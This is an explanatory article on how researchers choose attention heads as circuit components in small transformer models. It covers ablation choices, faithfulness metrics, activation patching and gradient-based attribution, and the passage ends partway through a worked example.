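# Selecting attention heads as circuit components in small transformer models

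## Attention heads, circuits and the problem of choosing among heads

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It consists of a stack of layers, each with several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, followed by a feed-forward block called the MLP. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour in terms of these parts. They often start by choosing one narrow task and asking which of the model's heads it depends on. The heads they select, sometimes together with other parts and the connections between them, make up a circuit.

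### One token through two layers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of the transformer that most later work on heads uses. As an example, suppose the name "Dursley" splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and a text that has already mentioned Mr Dursley arrives at "Mr D" again. The model should continue with "urs".

The model first looks up a vector for the latest token, "D". This vector, with some information about position mixed in, is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps separately at each token position. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$ when it enters a layer, the stream that leaves the layer is

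$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h a_i^h + m_i$$

where $a_i^h$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_i$ the output of the MLP.

A head consists of four learned matrices. Three of them turn the stream at a position into a query ($W_Q x_i$), a key ($W_K x_i$) and a value ($W_V x_i$). The head multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and a softmax turns the products into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values, which the fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps back to the size of the stream:

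$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector, and the formula omits layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each block. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form.

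Getting from "D" to "urs" takes two heads. In layer 0, a head at the earlier "urs" attends mostly to the token just before it and adds to the stream at "urs" the information that "D" came before. In layer 1, another head computes a query from the new "D", and this query best matches the key at "urs" because of the information the layer-0 head added. The layer-1 head therefore copies "urs" forward and raises its score. Researchers call the layer-0 head a previous-token head and the layer-1 head an induction head. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair as its standard example of a circuit.

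The previous-token head affects the output by changing where a later head attends. Early heads like this are hard to find because checking only what each head adds directly to the score of "urs" would miss them. Even in this tiny setting, the first account was incomplete. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in one of their diagrams, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also depend on a layer-0 head that attends to the last several tokens.

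The MLP processes each position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into the logits.

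### Why a head can come out on its own

The original transformer paper of 2017 did not present heads as separate units. It stacked the results of all heads in a layer, $r^1, r^2, \dots$, and multiplied the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut this matrix into a block for each head, and that the product is then a plain sum:

$$\left[W_O^1,\ W_O^2,\ \dots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h r^h$$

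So a researcher can delete one head's term, or replace it with another vector, without changing the other heads in that layer. This makes it reasonable to ask about L0H3 (head 3 of layer 0, counting from 0), not just layer 0 as a whole.

The residual stream is a sum, but changing one term also changes later ones. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector to the stream partway through the model changes the input to every later block. Those blocks respond non-linearly, so the final stream does not shift by that vector or by any simple function of it. Likewise, the measured effect of removing a head combines the loss of its own output with the response of everything downstream. That response is small for a head in the last layer but may be nearly the whole effect for a head in layer 0.

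### Nodes, edges and what the list leaves out

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, give the definition of a circuit that most work on heads follows. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components (heads, neurons, embeddings) and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, they knock out every node outside it and run what remains as a model in its own right. However, as *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes, some authors treat single heads as circuits, while others reserve the word for subgraphs with edges. An older definition uses directions in the model's activations as the nodes, rather than components.

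For the Dursley example, a circuit of nodes is a list of two heads. A circuit with edges also records that the previous-token head feeds the key of the induction head, not its query or value. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) distinguishes node-level from edge-level identification. Edges give more detail, but there are many more of them than nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, of which its algorithm kept 68 for a task about comparing years. Counting the same way, with separate edges into each head's query, key and value, gives 998 edges for a two-layer model with 16 heads per layer.

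A list of heads can also leave out MLPs that the task depends on. Wang and colleagues name 26 heads for their task, but apart from some early tests, they leave the MLPs in place in all their experiments. In those tests, the model still did the task well when they knocked out any one MLP except the first, but it failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. So the 26 heads do the task with the help of MLPs that nobody selected. The usual reason for concentrating on heads, which *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is that attention moves information while MLPs act more like a store. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that the MLPs contribute nothing to a given task.

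### Clean and corrupted prompts

Deleting a head can show that the model used it for something, but that might be grammar or recognising that the text is in English. To tie a head to one task, researchers compare two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Both are in English, have the same form and need a location to complete them, so only the landmark differs. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of every head, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one head's output replaced by the saved version. If the score of "Rome" falls and that of "Paris" rises, that head carries information about the landmark. A head that behaves the same way for both prompts shows no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily.

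The choice of corrupted prompt therefore decides what the search can find. If an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt replaces the Louvre prompt, the same procedure picks out the parts that track language. Both of these corrupted prompts swap one right answer for another, but some designs remove the right answer altogether. O'Neill and Bui, for example, pair "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" with a version ending in "19", which no year can sensibly complete. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this dependence on the contrast between prompts as the main weakness of what is still the dominant method. It proposes ranking components from gradients over paraphrases of a prompt, with no corrupted version.

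### The size of the search

Finding the best set of heads by testing every possible set is impractical even in a small model. A two-layer model with 16 heads per layer has 32 heads, each of which can be included or excluded, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible sets. Testing one set per second would take about 136 years.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Possible subsets |
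|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, two-layer version | 2 | 16 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 2.2 × 10⁴³ |

Including the 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small raises its number of possible subsets to about 9 × 10⁴⁶. Testing heads one at a time takes only 32 runs for a 32-head model and 144 for GPT-2 small, and testing pairs takes 496 and 10,296. But testing heads individually misses those that matter only in combination, so every practical method is a compromise between these small sets of tests and an infeasible test of every subset.

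In this literature, "small" roughly means models like these three. The TinyStories models learned from simple children's stories, and the two-layer version has 33 million parameters. Pythia-70M is the smallest commonly used model in a family that EleutherAI trained for studies of this kind. Researchers usually study circuits for ordinary English in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues still used it in November 2026, along with Pythia-160M.

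Small models take less compute to run, and their structure is simpler. Two layers is the minimum depth at which one head can build on another's output, so a two-layer model can show this interaction with few other components present. Selection methods also work better on small models. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) trained models of 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters to write database queries, then applied the same selection procedure to each. The procedure found useful sets of heads in the smallest model. In the larger two, it mostly flagged connections involving MLPs, and the few heads it returned recovered only 5–10% accuracy.

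It is an open question whether a result from a small model carries over to bigger ones. Induction heads do carry over, since Elhage and colleagues found them in large models too, built from a previous-token head in the same way. But Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran four tasks on three models with about a billion active parameters each and found that no two of the twelve task-model combinations depended on the same type of head to a similar degree. A general mechanism like induction seems more likely to transfer than a list of heads for one task.

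### Needed, enough, and what a head computes

"This head is part of the circuit" can mean that the model fails at the task without it, that it belongs to a set of heads that can do the task without the other heads, or that someone knows what it does. Even in a toy case, a head can meet one of these criteria but not another.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Head L0H0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in layer 1 raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words. Patching L0H0's corrupted output into the clean run stops the model from predicting "Prize", so the head is necessary. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run does not restore the prediction, because "Peace" is still missing, so the head is not sufficient. By the same two tests, the neuron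 is both necessary and sufficient.

The circuit includes L0H0 as well as the neuron, because the neuron's saved value came from a clean run in which L0H0 was intact. If the researcher keeps only the neuron and corrupts L0H0 as the model runs, L0H0 no longer supplies "Nobel" and the model loses the answer. This stricter test is the relevant one for a selected set of heads. The researcher replaces the output of every head outside the set, lets the heads in the set compute their own values, and measures how much of the performance remains.

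Redundancy creates the opposite problem. If either of two heads can supply the same information, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time will discard both. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that begin copying a name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the effect of removing the original head, so the test still detects that head but shows a third or less of its true effect. Sufficiency is too easy a test to pass, because the set of all 32 heads is always sufficient, and so are many smaller sets that still contain unnecessary heads. Heimersheim and Nanda say that work on circuits usually doesn't claim to have found the smallest one.

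A head's attention weights are a poor guide to whether a model relies on that head for a task. Xu used a task in which the model must name the person who receives an object, and picked the five heads in each model whose attention went most selectively to that person's name. In OLMoE 1B-7B, replacing these heads' outputs with averages lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for random heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, the same procedure *raised* accuracy by 7 points, even though the attention of the chosen heads made them look just as much like the mechanism.

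Selecting a head also does not explain how it works internally. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) breaks single heads down into directions in their weights, and finds that some directions slightly improve accuracy by drawing attention away from irrelevant tokens. A method that keeps or drops whole heads cannot detect these directions.

### The order of work

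Conmy and colleagues describe a routine that several earlier projects had followed largely by instinct. Researchers choose a task and a measure, decide how finely to divide the model, then patch repeatedly to remove the parts the task does not need. They repeat these steps with different prompts or finer units.

1. Choose a narrow behaviour, write clean and corrupted prompts for it, and pick a number that measures success, such as the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one.
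2. Decide what counts as a unit (a whole head, or a head at one token position) and whether the MLPs stay untouched.
3. Decide what replaces the output of a removed head.
4. Score every head, by removing it or by estimating what its removal would do.
5. Turn the scores into a set, with a cut-off or a step-by-step search.
6. Look again at the early layers for heads that act only through later ones.
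7. Remove everything outside the set, measure what remains, and compare it with random sets of the same size.
8. Work out what the surviving heads compute, and repeat the selection on other prompts.

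## Removing heads and measuring what the rest recover

Before scoring any head, a researcher has to choose what to substitute for a removed head's output and which metric to use for the remaining heads' performance on the task. Changing these choices can move the score of the same published circuit from below 0% to above 100%.

Wang and colleagues found that circuit in GPT-2 small, where it performs indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the right answer is "Mary". The model has to work out that a name comes next, which is true of every prompt in the data set, and which name it is, which changes from prompt to prompt. Replacement values differ mainly in whether they preserve the information that a name comes next.

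### What goes in place of a removed head

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This removes everything the head adds, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Later layers learned to work with that constant part, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for them. If performance falls, the head may have mattered, or the later layers may have received an input unlike any in training. Senthil Kumar (2026) avoids zeros for this reason in *Circuit Condensation*.

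*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a toy case in which one node does the whole task, while two others always output +1 and −1 and so cancel out. Setting just one of those two to zero ruins the answer, although neither has anything to do with the task. Replacing its output with its output on any other prompt would leave the answer intact, because the value would be the same.

Zero ablation can also make a set of heads look more important than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the proposed circuit on several languages when all other heads were set to zero. Yet removing that comparison set hurt the model much less than removing the circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have removed some that were interfering.

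Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps the information that a name comes next but not which name. It may be a vector that the head never produces on a real prompt, and an average over only a few prompts retains traces of their names.

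*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation by arguing that unusual values should hurt performance far more often than they help, so a high score is unlikely to be an accident. The paper also checks that removing the circuit itself destroys performance, and the Llama result shows why this check is useful.

Resample ablation, the swap from the Colosseum example, replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, usually the corrupted one. The head does produce this value on a real prompt, and the value preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. However, it also inserts specific wrong information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows the effect on a task in which Pythia-2.8B must name which of three sports an athlete plays. With every component mean-ablated, the model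 is right about 33% of the time, which is chance. With values from a prompt about an athlete who plays a different sport, it is right 0% of the time, because those values favour the wrong sport.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm that a replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of what the head knew about the prompt. Spoofing is the arrival of false information, which makes later layers treat the prompt as a different one or leaves them with a contradictory mixture. Only deletion reflects the head's importance, so they replace the head's output with the constant that does the least damage:

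$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x;\, \text{head} = a),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, and $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from it. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the replacement removes everything the head conveyed about it. The best constant does no more damage on average than any other replacement chosen without looking at the prompt, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value.

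For the median component on IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling within the data set. On this account, most of the damage measured with zero ablation comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking obtained with carefully matched corrupted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

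The best constants depend on which other components are removed, so the researcher has to retrain them for each candidate set. This rules out searches that test thousands of sets one after another. Training can also produce a constant that pushes the output towards names in general, so the method, like mean ablation, can hide a head whose contribution is the same on every prompt.

### Searching with one value and testing with another

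Miller and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program, so its correct circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to the head in the second layer, supplies that head only with position information, which is the same for every prompt. Zeroing this connection breaks the model but resampling it changes nothing, so whether it counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation method.

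Conmy and colleagues graded three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or approximated resampling, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead graded them against the resampling circuit and applied all three to connections, and each method recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include the components that determine that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits someone who takes that as given.

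A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on the ablation method in trained models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used resampling to find circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. The circuits' average accuracy ranged across the models from 0.42 to 0.96 under resampling and from 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models.

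The replacement value also affects the ranking of individual heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports how well removing one head at a time identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 when the head's output was replaced with zeros and 0.753 when it was replaced with its mean. A later worked example compares zero and mean ablation in a two-layer SQL model small enough to inspect.

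### What to measure

Recovered accuracy is the share of prompts that the model still gets right when a researcher ablates everything outside the selected set. It is easy to interpret but ignores how narrowly the right answer won. Logit difference, the right answer's score minus that of a chosen wrong answer, captures the margin but only for those two tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full model's probabilities $p$ for every possible next token $t$ with the ablated model's probabilities $q$:

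$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

KL divergence is 0 when the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly, and it has no upper limit. Senthil Kumar reports it alongside accuracy because a circuit can choose the right answer while its other predictions differ greatly from the model's. Its drawback is that it also counts differences unrelated to the task.

Faithfulness puts a measure $m$, usually the average logit difference, on a scale with two fixed points:

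$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$C$ is the model with only the selected set intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate component ablated. A set that does no better than $\varnothing$ scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

Suppose a model has to choose between two names on each of four prompts, and an answer is right when the logit difference is above 0. All the numbers here are invented.

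| What remains intact | Logit differences | Average | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 100% | 1.0 |
| No heads | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Set A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.3 |
| Set B | 9, 9, −1, −1 | 4 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Set C | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 6 | 100% | 1.4 |
| Set D | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 0% | −0.2 |

Set A gets every prompt right but recovers only $(0.5 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 30\%$ of the model's margin. Set B fails on half the prompts but has perfect faithfulness, because two very large margins make up for the two wrong answers. Someone comparing the sets would choose A on accuracy alone but B on faithfulness alone.

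Set C scores above 1 because it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small, and ablating them makes the model more confident. Set D scores below 0 because it keeps a head that makes the wrong name more likely and leaves out the heads that normally outweigh it.

Real circuits produce values like these too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M, built from learned features rather than heads. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report a faithfulness of −0.17 for an addition circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when they tested it on a different task, recalling which object is in which box. They also searched for a single circuit using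 an even mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, while circuits found on each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60. A circuit can therefore score high even if it combines two mechanisms.

The word "faithfulness" also covers several formulas, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same one. Wang and colleagues originally used the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. Miller and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the model's without subtracting a baseline, which would turn set A's 0.3 into 0.125. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the word for KL divergence, where lower is better.

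### How far published scores moved

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two tested their circuits the same way. The studies differed in the replacement value, in whether they ablated whole components or connections, and whether they did so at every token position or only some. Miller and colleagues then retested three of the published circuits.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, as well as the heads inside it at token positions where the circuit did not need them. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the median recovery well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating all outside heads without distinguishing between token positions lowered scores further. Scores also rose steadily with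 the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and were higher for prompts that name the recipient second than first.

The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the percentage, while taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 3/4.1, or 73%. Averaging the percentages gives the mean of 50% and 1,000%, which is 525%. A prompt on which the full model barely prefers the right answer can therefore dominate the result, and Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so an average of 87% did not mean that the circuit recovered about 87%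 on a typical prompt.

The second circuit completes argument names in Python documentation, in a four-layer model without MLPs. Its connections scored much better under mean ablation than under resampling, and its scores fell sharply when the test kept only the token positions its discoverers had specified. The third circuit identifies the sport an athlete plays, and its accuracy fell to 0% under resampling. That result does not refute its discoverers, because they wanted to find where the model recalls the sport rather than the whole circuit.

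Later work has explained part of this sensitivity without removing it. Under mean ablation and resampling, Li and Janson's search found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-made IOI circuit and did about 85% less damage. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage. Some of the IOI circuit's apparent weakness may therefore have come from spoofing by the ablated parts. A better constant does not solve the separate problem of the spread between prompts. In the same year, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts with the largest KL divergence between circuit and model, and found types of ordinary input on which the IOI circuit fails systematically.

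### Keeping a head or keeping a connection

We can test the result of a search that selects connections in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections and ablates all others. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In the Dursley example, edge-level evaluation would let the previous-token head affect only the key of the induction head. Source-level evaluation would also let it affect every other head in layer 1, the MLPs and the output.

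The difference is largest for early heads, which have the most components after them. In the two-layer model with 16 heads per layer, a layer-1 head has two outgoing connections, while a layer-0 head has 51: 48 to the queries, keys and values of layer 1, two to the MLPs and one to the output. Selecting one connection from a layer-0 head therefore also includes the other 50 under source-level evaluation.

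Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on their copying task. They tested the connections that their search had selected in every condition of a token-frequency experiment, which a later section covers. Across the five Pythia models, the accuracy of this shared core was 0.12–0.62 at edge level and 0.51–0.99 at source level. The gap between the two levels grew from 22 percentage points in the 70-million-parameter model to 85 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

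The 85-point figure applies to a deliberately incomplete set of connections. The whole circuits in the largest model already had 0.88 edge-level accuracy, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. Still, the result shows that source-level evaluation can make a set of connections look nearly complete when most of the performance comes from unselected connections.

Selecting whole heads keeps all their outgoing connections, so source-level evaluation is the right test of whether those heads are enough. It is far too lenient for testing whether information flows along particular routes between them. This fits Miller and colleagues' advice to test a circuit in the terms its discoverers used to specify it. Their finding that edge-level tests gave *higher* IOI scores is compatible with source-level tests being more lenient, because they measured logit difference, which can overshoot.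 Cutting more connections can also remove influences that suppress the right answer, and a score well above 100% is a worse match to the model than 87%.

### Scoring a method over many sizes

A search usually produces a ranking of components, and someone then has to choose how many to keep. Two methods may look different only because their authors stopped at different sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, get around this by building circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections. They calculate the faithfulness of each, using corrupted-prompt values for the ablated parts, and combine the results in two measures:

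$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. CPR is suited to finding components that help with the task, while CMD is suited to reproducing everything the model does, including what hurts its performance.

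A ranking that recovers nothing with half the connections, and everything only with all of them, has a CMD of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random rankings also score 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, scored 0.03. It scored 0.29 when Mueller and colleagues used means during the search, and 0.30 when they used optimal constants. They expected these higher scores because the test used corrupted-prompt values, so the result is not evidence that optimal constants are worse in general.

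Both measures can mislead. CPR rewards circuits that outperform the full model. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report CPR values of about 2.5 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 5.6 in Gemma-2 2B. With CMD, the usual procedure ranks connections by the size of their effect and ignores its sign. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that a method that correctly identifies harmful components therefore includes them in its small circuits and scores worse. Nikankin and colleagues address this by reserving a share of each circuit for connections that help.

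CMD also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people hope to understand. A method would still score about 0.07 if its circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 5% and matched the model perfectly from 10% upwards.

For head selection, the way Mueller and colleagues count circuit size matters as much as the formula. They count a component as all of its outgoing connections. In the two-layer model, a layer-0 head would count as 51 of the 998 connections, too many for any circuit of 5% or less, while a layer-1 head would count as only two. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the two methods that rank whole components had CMDs of 0.38 and 0.27, compared with 0.03 for their counterparts that rank connections. Mueller and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of connections that whole components add, so the scores do not show that the methods picked the wrong heads.

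## Scoring each head

The most direct way to score a head is to remove it, run the model again and record how much the measure changes. This takes a separate run for every head, so researchers have developed estimates that score all heads in a few runs. The estimates are usually accurate for attention heads in small models, but they can miss early heads that act through later ones.

### Removing one head at a time

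*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) examines how many heads a trained model can do without. The experiment used a translation model with 96 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The researchers set one head's output to zero at a time and measured the change in BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Only eight heads made a statistically significant difference, and removing four of those eight improved the translations.

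To remove many heads at once, they needed an order to remove them in. They multiplied each head's output $a_h$ by a switch $\xi_h$, normally set to 1, and measured how sensitive the loss $L$ is to the switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|a_h \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

One forward and one backward pass per prompt give this score for every head. Michel and colleagues removed heads starting with the lowest scores, and could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in the language model BERT before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond that point it fell sharply. Ordering heads by this gradient score also worked better than ordering them by the effect of removing each one alone, so the exact effect of removing a single head is not necessarily the best guide to removing many together.

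Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents a head's helpful effects on some prompts from cancelling its harmful effects on others. Michel and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer, which is riskier when looking for a circuit because heads in a layer the task barely uses can then score as high as heads in a layer it depends on.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching, the swap from the Colosseum example, gives each head a score for one task. In noising, a researcher puts the head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, lets all later components recompute, and records the change in the measure as the score. Denoising puts the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much this restores the right answer.

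Noising and denoising can pick out different heads. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, noising finds the head that copies "Nobel" forward, but denoising misses it. When two heads are redundant, denoising finds both, but noising misses them because each can compensate for the other.

Denoising scores also depend on the corrupted prompt. Nanda points out a problem in *Attribution Patching* with IOI prompts that swap the two names, which changes the logit difference from $+x$ to $-x$. A patch that only damages the output, leaving both names equally likely, brings the difference to 0 and appears to recover half the behaviour. Using a third name in the corrupted prompt largely avoids this. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used that design in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and measured an average logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a patch that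 leaves both names equally likely counts as almost no recovery.

Patching every head in one direction takes one forward pass for each of the two prompts in a pair, plus one per head. This comes to 34 passes per pair for a 32-head model and 146 for GPT-2 small. Testing heads separately at each token position multiplies the number of patched passes by the prompt length. Path patching, which lets a patch reach only one later component, takes even more passes.

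### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Nanda's attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate. Let $m(a)$ be the measure as a function of one head's output $a$, with the rest of the clean run free to respond. If $a'$ is the head's output on the corrupted prompt, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes supply $a$ and $a'$ for every head, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the total is roughly four forward passes, however many heads the model has. Nanda calculated that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would be about 30,000 times faster this way.

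Suppose a head's output consists of just two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the logit difference is (1.2, −0.4). The estimated effect of the patch is

$$(0.5-2)\times 1.2 + (2-1)\times(-0.4) = -1.8 - 0.4 = -2.2$$

If the clean logit difference is 3, its estimated value after patching this head is 0.8. Replacing the head's output with zeros instead gives an estimated change of −2.0. The formula of Michel and colleagues gives the absolute value of that change, 2.0, for this prompt if the logit difference replaces the loss, so their score is attribution patching with zero ablation.

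Nanda found that the estimate works well for head outputs in GPT-2 small but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) later measured the correlation between estimated and exact patching effects in the same model, using 100 IOI prompt pairs. It was 0.979 for attention outputs and 0.195 for MLP outputs. Nanda's explanation for the first MLP is that it acts as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the effect of a small step away from one token to predict the effect of switching to another.

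### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to connections, which is edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is the change in $u$'s output times the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$s(u \to v) = (a_u' - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{input}_v}$$

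The same three passes supply everything needed for all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small.

EAP can be a poor approximation to real patching. Syed and colleagues compared the two in the four-layer model that completes Python documentation, and the EAP estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimates also tended to be about twice as large as the exact effects. That model has no MLPs, so the errors must come from attention and layer normalisation. Yet the EAP ranking recovered the published circuits better than the step-by-step search of Conmy and colleagues on two of three tasks. A ranking can be useful even if the estimated sizes are wrong, as long as the important connections are near the top.

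EAP fails with KL divergence as the measure. The divergence between the clean run and itself is 0, the minimum, so every gradient at that point is zero and so is every score.

### When the gradient is flat

A similar failure can hide a single important head. Suppose a layer-0 head affects the answer only by changing where a layer-1 head attends, and the layer-1 head splits its attention between two tokens. Its attention weight on the correct token is then $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the correct token's pre-softmax score minus the other token's. Let the logit difference be $4\sigma(z)$.

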